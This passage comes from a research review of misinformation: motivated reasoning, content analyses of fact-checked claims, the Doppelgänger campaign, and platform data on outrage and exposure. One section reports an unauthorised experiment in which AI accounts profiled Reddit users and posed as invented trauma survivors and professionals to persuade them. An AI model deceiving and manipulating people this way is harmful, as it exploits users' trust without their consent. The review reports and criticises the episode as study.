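Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans. Kahan and Peters had argued that earlier failures to replicate it might come from small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro's team first confirmed with one of the original researchers that their sample was representative enough. Each participant saw the table presented as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

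People were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side, and 8.1 points more likely after accounting for what they already believed about the policy. But numeracy helped people just as much when the answer went against their side as when it suited it. On gun control, the partisan gap was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest. This is the opposite of the 2017 pattern, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

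Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent success, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results, but the count depends on how success is defined. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues used data about immigration and reported reproducing the effect, but found no extra polarisation among highly numerate people. Stagnaro's team lists that study as a failure. In a 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, one critic questioned another of the failures, a study mainly about reducing bias.

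The evidence is now fairly strong that politics distorts how people read such a table, and weak that the distortion grows with numeracy.

### More accurate and more biased

For news headlines, however, Sultan and colleagues found that political fit affected better analytic thinkers more, a pattern they call motivated reflection. The estimate was 0.16, about half the average effect of political fit (0.29). They advise caution because the estimate is modest.

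A person can be both more accurate and more biased than another. The next table compares the share of headlines that an average reader and a reader one unit higher in analytic thinking would call true. It is a rough illustration that treats the estimates as distances on the bell curves of signal detection theory.

| Headline | Average reader | Better analytic thinker |
|---|---|---|
| True and congenial | 80% | 88% |
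| True and uncongenial | 61% | 60% |
| False and congenial | 37% | 24% |
| False and uncongenial | 18% | 6% |

Better thinkers accept fewer false headlines, whether the headlines suit their side or go against it, and more true headlines that suit their side. They are no more likely to accept true headlines that go against their side, because their general caution and stronger partisan bias cancel the gain in discernment. They would therefore be less likely to believe disinformation that suits their politics, but no more likely to accept an accurate correction from the other side.

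### Harder questions

Bias may also depend on how hard a claim is to judge. In the working paper *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a difficult news quiz about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. They identified people's leanings from their views on each topic rather than their party.

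Their model gives a reader a reward of 1 for a correct answer that suits their views, a smaller reward of 1 − v for a correct answer that does not, and nothing for a wrong answer. The number v measures how much the reader dislikes the unwelcome truth. Suppose that true and false stories are equally common, and that the reader's own judgement is right with probability q. If they judge an unwelcome story to be true, answering "true" pays better on average only if:

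q × (1 − v) > 1 − q

With v = 0.5, q must be above two-thirds. A reader who is 90% reliable on an easy question will admit the unwelcome truth, while one who is 60% reliable on a hard question will do better by giving the answer they prefer. The same dislike of the truth therefore produces more bias when questions are harder. (In the full model, readers also choose how much effort to make.)

Cefala and colleagues found more motivated reasoning than earlier studies that used easier questions. The comparison is indirect, because the earlier studies were mostly American and usually measured party loyalty.

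A pair of experiments supports the idea more directly. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed participants a table like Kahan's, with data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants were more accurate when the correct answer suited their ideology. When they saw the table again, explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Seeing the table twice cannot explain the larger improvement, because participants in both experiments did so.

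In the European quiz, people with more education or higher scores on a reasoning test judged news better, even when the correct answer went against their views. But on science, which included public health and conspiracy theories, more educated people were no better at judging news and were more biased. They also held stronger opinions. In the model's terms, they may be no less capable on science but have a higher v.

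Participants then took the quiz again with hints that were informative but sometimes wrong. They were less willing to give up an answer that suited their views. Cefala and colleagues take this as a sign that one-sided news is not the main reason for biased opinions. But some of the reluctance could be reasonable, since a person confident of an answer should not abandon it for an unreliable hint.

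### Traits behind good and bad judgement

Hubeny and colleagues examined whether each of 15 traits was related to people's scores for discernment, acceptance threshold or partisan bias. They tested 274 Americans on political headlines and 222 people, mostly British, on statements about COVID-19 vaccines. All three scores helped to explain who accepted false claims.

Only the traits' links with discernment held up in both studies. People had better discernment if they scored higher on cognitive reflection (correlations of 0.30 and 0.32) or on open-minded thinking (0.28 and 0.37), which includes a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Discernment was worse among people who tended to believe in secret plots (−0.14 and −0.48) or who found randomly generated sentences profound (−0.25 and −0.22). The four traits overlap so much that most of their connection with discernment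 comes from what they share.

No trait reliably predicted partisan bias, though the researchers had expected 10 to. People with a greater need to belong were slightly less biased, although they should be more biased if people protect their standing in a group. Open-minded thinking did not reduce bias in either study. The samples were too small to detect a modest link like the one between bias and analytic thinking in Sultan and colleagues' data. Randomly assigning people to teams can produce partisan bias within minutes, so the bias may depend more on the situation than on personality.

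None of these correlations shows that a trait causes good judgement. Reflective people may also know more or follow better news sources. Some participants may pay more attention to surveys, which would improve both their reflection scores and their judgements of headlines. Training people to be reflective might therefore help much less than the correlations suggest.

### Vaccines, climate and Ukraine

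Which traits matter also seems to depend on the topic. In the summer of 2024, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, surveyed 3,025 Italians, chosen to match the population by sex, age and region. Each person judged six headlines about one topic. On average, people correctly judged 73% of headlines about the war in Ukraine, 70% of those about climate change and 67% of those about vaccination.

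The researchers suggest that science is harder for most people to judge, although Ukraine was also prominent in the news at the time. The differences are small and come from 18 headlines that the researchers chose and rewrote to be about equally hard. Other headlines could easily change the order of the topics.

Poor judgement was most strongly linked to distrust of scientists and a preference for common sense over expertise, followed by right-wing views and, more weakly, belief in secret plots. People who enjoy thinking did slightly better. So did people who dislike uncertainty, perhaps because a test with right and wrong answers made them careful. The whole model explained only 13% of the variation in scores.

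Right-wing views and belief in conspiracy theories were linked to worse judgement mainly on vaccination, where arguments from the pandemic may still have divided Italians along political lines. The paper swaps the two estimates between its text and its table, so it is unclear which link was stronger. The researchers matched the headlines for difficulty but not for political slant, so part of the gap between left and right may come from which side the false headlines favoured. Because each person judged only one topic, the survey cannot show whether people misled about vaccines would also have been misled about Ukraine.

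## What analyses of real disinformation find in the messages

In most of the experiments and surveys so far, researchers picked the claims and sometimes rewrote them. Other researchers study what misleading messages are usually like by collecting real ones and counting the devices they use, a method called content analysis. It can show how often messages cite a nurse or mention children, but not whether this convinces anybody, because it doesn't involve readers.

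### A map of 214,646 claims

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) made an unusually broad count of this kind in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, partly to teach the results to readers. They used 214,646 claims recorded in ClaimReview, a shared format in which fact-checking organisations record the claims they examine. The claims date from January 2019 to April 2024 and were checked by 236 organisations working in 51 languages. About a third are in English. Fact-checkers had rated 76% of the claims false or misleading and 4% true, with the rest in between.

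OpenAI's language model GPT-4o processed each claim in its original language and listed up to five persuasive tactics. This produced about 28,000 different descriptions, which two researchers merged into 48 strategies. They then sorted most of these into 13 groups. The table leaves out two groups that each appear in about 5% of claims.

| Group of strategies | Share of claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
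| Authority | 65% | Citing an expert or institution, scientific jargon |
| Emotional appeal | 65% | Charged language, dramatised events |
| Manipulating information | 34% | Exaggeration, misleading statistics |
| Appeal to fear | 30% | Warnings of danger |
| Commitment and consistency | 27% | Cherry-picked facts that support an existing belief |
| Social proof | 21% | Personal stories, "everyone knows" |
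| Hiding information | 18% | Missing context, vagueness |
| Fabricating information | 12% | Statements without evidence, inventions |
| Vivid imagery | 11% | Detailed scenes |
| Unity | 7% | Appeals to identity or nation, scapegoating |
| Conspiracy theory | 5.5% | Secret plots by powerful people |

The figure for emotion includes emotional scenarios as well as emotional wording, so a report of a child's death could count even if it is calmly written.

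Guo and colleagues conclude that misinformation distorts information more often than it invents it. That is plausible, but the comparison depends on how they grouped the strategies. False attribution, which means citing a reputable source in support of something false or misleading, appears in 24% of claims. They put it under authority, although some of those citations must be inventions. Cherry-picking, a kind of distortion, appears in 20% of claims and is in yet another group. The fabrication group covers 12% of claims, but most of these are statements that offer no evidence. Only 1.2% of claims are labelled "fabrication" itself, perhaps because a well-made invention reads like a true report.

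Authority and emotion often appear in the same claim, but each is used in about 65% of claims, so they would appear together in about 42% by chance. Guo and colleagues compared each pair of strategies with a random baseline that kept the number of labels on each claim and the overall frequency of each strategy, because a claim can have only a limited number of labels. Authority and emotion appeared together no more often than expected. Fear and fabrication appeared together about 1.4 times as often as expected. Conspiracy theories also appeared with both fear and fabrication more often than expected in all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims.

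Part of this cluster may come from the definitions. The researchers define a conspiracy theory as often lacking sufficient evidence and "unverified claims" as statements without evidence, so a claim could get both labels for the same reason. However, fear and fabrication still went together after they removed every claim labelled a conspiracy theory.

The mix of strategies varies by topic and language. Health claims make up 17% of the collection but about a third of the claims that use fear or allege a conspiracy. Emotional appeals appear in 80% of Arabic claims and 49% of German ones, while fear appears in 20% of Arabic claims and 45% of German ones. These differences may reflect which claims people spread in each language, which ones fact-checkers choose to examine, or how GPT-4o labels claims in each language.

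### Why identity looks rare

Of the claims, 1.3% openly appeal to the reader's identity and 0.6% set "us" against "them". These figures seem low, given how reliably people favour claims that suit their side. One reason they are low is that a fact-checker's record leaves out much of the original message. The Hillside message might be recorded as "One in twenty Hillside water tests failed this spring", without "our", "neighbours" or the nurse.

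A claim can also appeal to a group through its topic. The claim that Republicans rigged the voting machines doesn't contain the word "we", but it fits Democrats' political views better than Republicans', so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it will appeal to a given reader. Nearly 30% of the claims in the collection are about politics and government, and another 13% are about international relations and conflicts.

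The speaker matters too, but labeling the text of a claim doesn't show whether the reader trusts the account that posted it. GPT-4o listed an average of 4.3 tactics per claim, close to the limit of five, so the limit may hide further cues. A faint appeal to identity could easily be left out in favor of more obvious tactics, such as citing an expert or using a frightening image.

Repetition has a similar problem. It appears within 0.4% of claims, but a campaign can repeat a claim for months without any one message containing repetition.

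### The comments on Reddit

Longer messages leave more room for identity cues. An unusual collection of such messages comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts that posted more than 1,500 comments there from November 2024 to March 2025.

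For some of the replies, a language model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Models then wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model picked the one it rated most persuasive, and an account posted it after a random delay.

The accounts posed as invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the news site iAfrica, the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent.

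The forum's rules require people to disclose AI-written posts. The researchers told the moderators only on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The moderators asked the university to block publication, discipline the researchers and apologise. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), and the leader of the study received a formal warning.

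Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent, but also to the researchers profiling people without permission, impersonating victims of trauma and treating a community as a laboratory. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that research rules built around individual consent may not account for harm to a whole community. The moderators disputed that the experiment was necessary, telling Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users. Some users also questioned the science, because the researchers could not be sure the accounts replying to them belonged to humans.

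Reddit later let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them, arguing that ignoring the episode would not make such systems less risky. Their counts follow.

| What the comment does | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Claims an identity for the writer | 43% |
| Refers to the identity of the reader or others | 46% |
| Does either of these | 67% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a study or law | 75% |
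| Claims personal experience | 65% |
| Uses a vivid case to suggest that something is common (an availability cue) | 44% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93% |

Nearly every comment claimed authority of some kind. Citing an outside source is not necessarily manipulative, since the source may be real and relevant. A claim of personal experience, such as "I work in a hospital", may also be true and worth knowing when a human makes it. A language model wrote the comments in this collection, so every such claim was a false source cue, even where the argument that followed was sound.

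The 67% figure for identity is probably too high as a measure of appeals to the reader's own group. One comment counted as identity targeting because it mentioned teenagers in a discussion of mental health diagnoses. The 43% figure for comments that claimed an identity is more reliable.

The language model Llama 3.3 labelled the comments. Two people checked 400 of its labels for cognitive biases, and the model matched them about 95% of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed treat that figure as an upper limit because they had already used the same 400 examples to improve their instructions to the model. They also overstate one result in their summary, where they list confirmation bias among the cues found in the large majority of comments, although the count is 24%.

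Jaidka and Ahmed compare the comments with human arguments on the same forum, using earlier studies in which most human arguments made no claim to authority. Those studies did not cover the same discussions, so the comparison is rough. Jaidka and Ahmed also did not test whether comments with more of these cues won more deltas. The counts describe what the models wrote, and only experiments can show whether tailoring a message in this way persuades people.

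### The Doppelgänger campaign

The text of a message rarely reveals who paid for it or why, but leaked files and court papers reveal both for the campaign known as Doppelgänger. It began in 2022 with copies of established news organisations' websites, and its aims included weakening support for Ukraine. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examines more than 3,000 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that was one of the main organisations behind the campaign. The US Department of Justice says that the Russian presidential administration directed the campaign.

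The campaign used all four features that the Hillside message shows. Its staff were to write with "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information", according to internal documents quoted in The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns*. They were also to keep repeating that this was what was really happening and that the official media would never show it. The preference for realistic information fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion that distortion is more common than invention. The claim about the official media gives readers a reason to distrust anyone who contradicts the message.

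The operators appealed to identity largely through their choice of audience. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) reports that, besides copying real outlets, they created new websites for LGBTQ+ people, farm workers in Texas and Jewish Americans. In one document the company described its aim as escalating "internal tensions" in countries allied with the United States. Axios' *Russia backed widespread election interference scheme, DOJ says* (2024) reports that the imitated outlets included the *Washington Post* and Fox News, which appeal to different political sides.

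The company relied on events to stir emotion. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) found that the company often had advertisements running on Facebook within 48 hours of an event. These events included the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 and the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. The company also drew its own cartoons, and the researchers matched 76 of them to 360 advertisements. The campaign later turned to indirect, "soft-sell" language.

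The campaign exploited mental shortcuts mainly through its copied websites, since a reader who trusts a newspaper may not check the web address. On X, some accounts published posts and others amplified them, according to the German research organisation CeMAS. This makes a post look popular before any real reader has seen it.

These records establish intent far better than any word count could, but they are weaker evidence of success. Linna (2025), in a report for the European defence body Finabel, repeats the finding that the company put out about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024, but these figures measure effort. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that the company's advertisements drew more than 123,000 clicks in the European Union after the EU sanctioned it in July 2023. That is about 15 clicks for each of the more than 8,000 advertisements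 they detected.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia conclude that others have overestimated the campaign's impact and that the company used countermeasures to its advantage. Bouchaud and colleagues found that the company tracked press coverage and researchers' reports about itself to judge how well it was doing. Alarmed reporting may therefore have helped it look effective to its funders.

The operation nonetheless continued without a break from 2022 to 2026, according to DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026). An offshoot, Matryoshka, which spreads fake media videos, was active before the 2026 elections in Sweden and several German states. In Germany it made up allegations about little-known state politicians, according to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*.

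### Intent, exposure and effect

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia, 6% to China and nearly two-thirds to neither, but warns that its sample is selective and does not represent all such activity. Hired services make intent harder to trace, because the same network could post for different customers. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (2026) describes a partly AI-run network of about 1,200 accounts on X, which it believes a state bought from a company in East Asia.

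Content analysis also doesn't measure how many people saw a message. In Guo and colleagues' map, a claim that reached ten people counts as much as one that reached ten million. Fear could therefore make up more or less than 30% of what people see, depending on whether frightening claims spread further than others.

Bias triggers do not always go with more engagement. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Triggers in COVID-19 Misinformation Tweets*, Ng, Zhou and Carley (2024) used software to look for triggers of eight biases in about 3.55 million tweets from 2020 and 2021, half of them by automated accounts. In automated tweets, triggers for availability bias went with 28% fewer favourites and 34% fewer retweets, while triggers for cognitive dissonance went with small increases. These are correlations, and engagement is a poor measure of belief. The study also defined availability by how much an account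 retweeted and quoted others, whereas Jaidka and Ahmed looked for vivid cases in the text, so the two studies' figures for availability are not comparable.

Some authors go from identifying cues in messages to claiming effects on readers without noticing. In *Engineering Belief*, Wilbur (2025) coded pro-Kremlin texts for signs of bias and reports in the summary that repetition, emotional tone and ambiguity "consistently increase perceived credibility". No readers took part in the study, and Wilbur states in the methods section that it did not measure persuasion.

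### The same devices in true messages

True, well-meant messages can use the same persuasion strategies as disinformation. A health service that wants parents to vaccinate their children might quote a doctor and tell the story of a child who died of measles, which would use authority, emotion, fear and a vivid case. Guo and colleagues compared the strategies they had identified in disinformation with 23 persuasion techniques that other researchers had listed for news articles, which need not be false. Twenty of the 23 had a full or partial match.

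The analysis does not show how often true messages use such devices. Only 4.3% of the claims in the map, about 9,200, were rated true, and Guo and colleagues did not compare them with the false ones. Such a comparison would be of little use for judging ordinary news, because fact-checkers mostly examine statements that somebody already doubts.

The missing number decides how useful a device is as a warning sign. Suppose that 10% of the messages a person sees are false, and that false messages use each device as often as the map suggests. Suppose also that half of true messages cite an authority, but only 0.5% allege a secret plot. The chance that a message is false is then:

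Message that cites an authority: (0.1 × 0.65) / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 13%

Message that alleges a plot: (0.1 × 0.055) / (0.1 × 0.055 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 55%

Citing an authority is twelve times as common as alleging a plot among false messages, but it barely moves the estimate from 10%. However, the two rates for true messages are guesses. If true messages alleged a plot as often as false ones do, 5.5% of the time, the allegation would leave the estimate at 10%.

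## What platform records show about exposure, sharing and effect

Social media companies, unlike content analysts, can see how many people a message reached and what those people did next. Some researchers have had access to part of the companies' records. These records show what people shared, whereas participants in most experiments only say what they would share. The records do not show what people believe.

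### Outrage on Facebook and Twitter

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) tested whether outrage helps false and misleading news spread. They define moral outrage as a mix of anger and disgust at something a person sees as morally wrong. Their American data, from 2017 and 2020–2021, cover 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets by 24,007 people. They also ran two experiments with 1,475 people in total.

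The researchers could not check a million articles one by one, so they classified each link by its website, using professional ratings of news sites. This method is rough because unreliable sites also publish true stories, and the *Chicago Tribune*'s misleading headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination would probably have counted as reliable news. They measured outrage on Facebook by the number of Angry reactions to a link, and on Twitter with software that detects outrage in replies, which is a more specific measure.

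Links to unreliable sites drew more outrage than links to reliable ones in all eight comparisons, four on Facebook and four on Twitter. On Facebook, the regression coefficients averaged 1.79 and ranged from 1.23 to 2.33, where zero would mean no difference. On Twitter, the odds of outrage in the replies were on average 1.86 times as high for unreliable links, with a range from 1.35 to 2.66. At that average, if a reliable link had a 20% chance of an outraged reply, an unreliable one would have about a 32% chance.

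Unreliable links drew more outrage than reliable ones. Different audiences are unlikely to explain this, because one comparison on each platform used reliable and unreliable links posted by the same people. Other comparisons used links posted by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans. The agency presumably chose its reliable links to provoke people too, but its unreliable ones still drew more outrage.

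Outrage was also associated with sharing. In the table, a higher number means a stronger link between the two. The Facebook figures are regression coefficients, where 0 means no link, and the Twitter figures are ratios, where 1 means no link, so the figures can't be compared across platforms.

| Links studied | Facebook, reliable sites | Facebook, unreliable sites | Twitter, reliable sites | Twitter, unreliable sites |
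|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that the Russian accounts posted, 2017 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 2.42 | 3.31 |
| Sites that the Russian accounts used, 2020–21 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 5.39 | 9.05 |
| Links of both kinds that the same people posted, 2020–21 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 10.15 | 6.89 |

When the same Twitter users had posted links to both reliable and unreliable news, outrage was more strongly associated with sharing for the reliable news. So outrage seems to help news of any quality spread, and unreliable sites benefit mainly because they provoke more of it.

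These are correlations, and a post that many people see will collect both angry replies and shares. The pattern on Facebook held when the researchers allowed for audience size, but an experiment is better evidence of cause. They showed 730 Americans 20 headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. A pilot study had identified which ones provoked outrage. People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines (an estimate of 0.25, p = 0.003), and no less willing to share false headlines than true ones. Outrage made the same difference to both kinds. (The paper gives p = 0.09 for that comparison, but this must be a misprint, since the estimate is −0.002 and its interval runs from −0.31 to 0.31.)

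Facebook's data also show when people share a link without opening it, and links with more Angry reactions had more of these unread shares. The association was clearly stronger for unreliable sites in 2017 (0.63 against 0.50), but barely stronger when the same people had posted both kinds of link (0.31 against 0.30). McLoughlin and colleagues see this as a sign that outrage makes people share for reasons other than accuracy. However, they found similar results for every emotional reaction, including happy ones. They also counted unread shares, not the proportion of shares that were unread, and a link that people share more will usually have more unread shares.

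### How outrage can spread a claim that people doubt

In the laboratory, emotional wording made false claims less believable, which seems to conflict with the finding that outrage helps them spread. Part of the explanation is that Phillips and colleagues varied only the wording of each claim, while McLoughlin and colleagues compared headlines about different events.

People can share a claim without believing it. Someone who posts a story about a corrupt minister may be condemning corruption, or showing friends which party they support. McLoughlin and colleagues speculate that outrage may also protect the sharer's reputation, because if the story turns out to be false, the sharer can reply that it would have been outrageous if true. Some people also share an article to complain that it is false, and platforms that promote whatever gets a strong reaction may then show it to more people.

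These motives differ from inattention, the explanation that Pennycook and Rand favour. A reminder about accuracy might stop someone who forgot to think about it, but it might not stop someone who is taking a stand. McLoughlin and colleagues therefore expect such reminders to work less well on stories that provoke outrage, although they did not test this.

Their second experiment asked 745 people to rate how accurate the headlines were. Outrage had no significant effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones, but the estimate was imprecise (0.15, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.68). The whole difference in ratings between true and false headlines was 0.65, so the experiment cannot rule out a large effect of outrage on judgement.

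Wider sharing could produce more believers even if each reader is more doubtful. Suppose a calm version of the Hillside message reaches 1,000 parents and 30% believe it, producing 300 believers. If an angry version reaches 3,000 parents and only 25% believe it, it produces 750. At these rates, the angry version produces more believers whenever it reaches more than 1.2 times as many parents.

To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to follow the same claim from one person to the next. They could randomly assign volunteers to see a calm or an angry version in their feeds, then record who shared it and who received it. Some days later they could ask the recipients, and similar people who had never seen the claim, what they believed. They would also need to ask the sharers whether they had believed it. McLoughlin and colleagues measured sharing and accuracy ratings in separate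 groups, and did not study the people who would have received the headlines.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

For one disinformation campaign, researchers have compared what appeared in people's feeds with how they voted. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election. With the users' consent, the researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts those users followed. They used Twitter's published list of accounts it attributed to foreign campaigns to count how many posts from those accounts had appeared in each person's timeline, but they could not tell which posts a person had read.

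In the last month of the campaign, respondents' timelines contained an average of 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. But over the whole campaign, 1% of respondents received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. If the last month followed the same pattern, the top 1%, about 15 people, would have received about 280 Russian posts a day each, and the 90% who received the fewest would have averaged about one every eleven days.

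People received most of the posts through reposts by ordinary accounts they followed. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who had received more of the posts changed their minds more. They asked about eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and about how far apart the candidates seemed. They found no meaningful relationship. Because a study with too little data can miss an effect, they also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out a change of more than 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect.

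The estimate for votes is less precise. The model predicts that Trump's vote among the respondents was 0.18 percentage points lower than if nobody had received the posts, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so this estimate alone cannot exclude an effect as large as the margin in a close state. The other findings strengthen the case against a decisive effect, since most users received very few of the posts and the heaviest recipients needed little persuading.

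The results depend heavily on the roughly 15 people who received 70% of the posts, and they did not receive them at random. With so few people, the study provides little evidence about how hundreds of such posts a day affect a person. It also did not cover Facebook or the hacking of politicians' emails, which was part of the wider Russian effort.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Years of argument about whether Russia had decided the election may have reduced trust in elections, and perhaps made some people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Researchers could not detect this effect by counting posts in people's timelines.

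### Vaccine stories on Facebook

A message can also matter because a very large number of people see it once. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of stories about COVID-19 vaccines on American Facebook users in the first three months of 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they first ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was dangerous reduced those intentions most, whether or not the headlines were true.

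The researchers then used ratings from other participants and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links. Finally, they multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of views Facebook had recorded.

The calculation for falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged is easy to reproduce. CIDRAP's *Study*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives 8.7 million views for these links, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of all the vaccine links. Facebook had about 233 million American users, and false claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points in the experiments:

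Views per user: 8.7 million / 233 million = 0.037

Effect per user: 0.037 × 1.5 points = 0.056 points

This is close to the published estimate of 0.05 points. For unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, the published estimate is 2.28 points per user, 46 times as large. Unflagged stories were less persuasive per view than flagged ones, but they had hundreds of millions of views. If the total had been 500 million, for example, the average user would have seen about 2.1 of them, and each view would have needed to lower intentions by about 1.1 points to produce the 2.28-point estimate.

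The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives the political example of the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election, which was about nine military ballots, seven of them for Trump, found in the rubbish. The story was true, but the headline did not give these numbers.

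Allen and her co-authors estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged stories. A drop of 2.28 points among 233 million users would be about 5.3 million people, so their estimate already allows for many people who say they will get vaccinated but do not. It is still rough, because the experiments measured intentions just after people had read a headline, which someone scrolling through a feed may barely notice. Adding up views also assumes that the fifth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. If repeated headlines have less effect, the calculation exaggerates the impact of the unflagged stories, which people saw more often.

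The finding that unflagged stories had a larger effect than flagged ones is much more reliable than the figure of 3 million. Even if the unflagged stories had only a tenth of their estimated effect, it would still be more than four times that of the flagged ones. But this is evidence about misleading content, not necessarily about disinformation, because a newspaper may write an alarming headline to attract readers without intending to deceive them about vaccines.

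### The dispute over total harm

Some researchers think the public overestimates the harm. In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Altay, Berriche and Acerbi argue that people do not believe everything they see online, so many likes and shares are not evidence of belief. They also argue that misinformation influences behaviour less than people suppose, because it often reaches those who already agree with it. Eady and colleagues found the same pattern of exposure for the Russian accounts.

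Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, object to large numbers cited without a comparison. Facebook said that as many as 126 million Americans might have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency, but these posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Fake news websites account for about 0.1% of the American media diet when television is included. Yet Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Similarly, in a 2024 survey reported in *Perceptions of health misinformation on social media*, 82% of American adults said they saw some or a lot of false or misleading health information on social media.

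Budak and colleagues also warn against using shares to measure what people see. One American study found that fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. This limits how far the findings on outrage apply to ordinary users, because Angry reactions and shares come from people who choose to react in public.

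Their review also puts less blame on recommendation algorithms than popular accounts do. When researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, they saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the usual feed, and their political attitudes did not measurably change in three months. People who watch a lot of extremist video mostly seek it out. David Rothschild, one of the reviewers, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to go to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

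Other researchers reply that these figures leave out too much. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* that misinformation is not rare under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it does affect important beliefs and behaviour. The vaccine study supports them on the first point, because flagged falsehoods made up 0.3% of views but misleading stories as a whole had many times more. It also supports Budak and colleagues, since the flagged falsehoods that worry the public most had little total effect. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which content to count.

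A low average can also hide a heavily affected minority. During the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users saw 80% of the links to dubious sites. Suppose that fake news makes up 0.1% of the average person's media diet, that 1% of people account for 80% of it, and that everyone consumes the same amount of media. Fake news would then make up 8% of the heavy consumers' diet and 0.02% of everyone else's. Heavy consumers may already hold extreme views, but fake news could still keep them committed or encourage some to act. Budak and colleagues share this concern and want platforms to report what their heaviest consumers of false content see.

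Randomised trials are badly suited to finding effects that are concentrated in a few people or build up slowly. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (National Academies, 2025) points out that trials estimate an average, which can be near zero even if a few people change a great deal. It also compares repeated exposure to water dripping on a rock, where each drop has no measurable effect but the rock slowly changes shape.

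Whether effects build up in this way depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose that each false story a person sees raises a belief by an amount s, and that a fraction f of the accumulated increase fades before the next story. After many stories, the increase levels off at:

s / f

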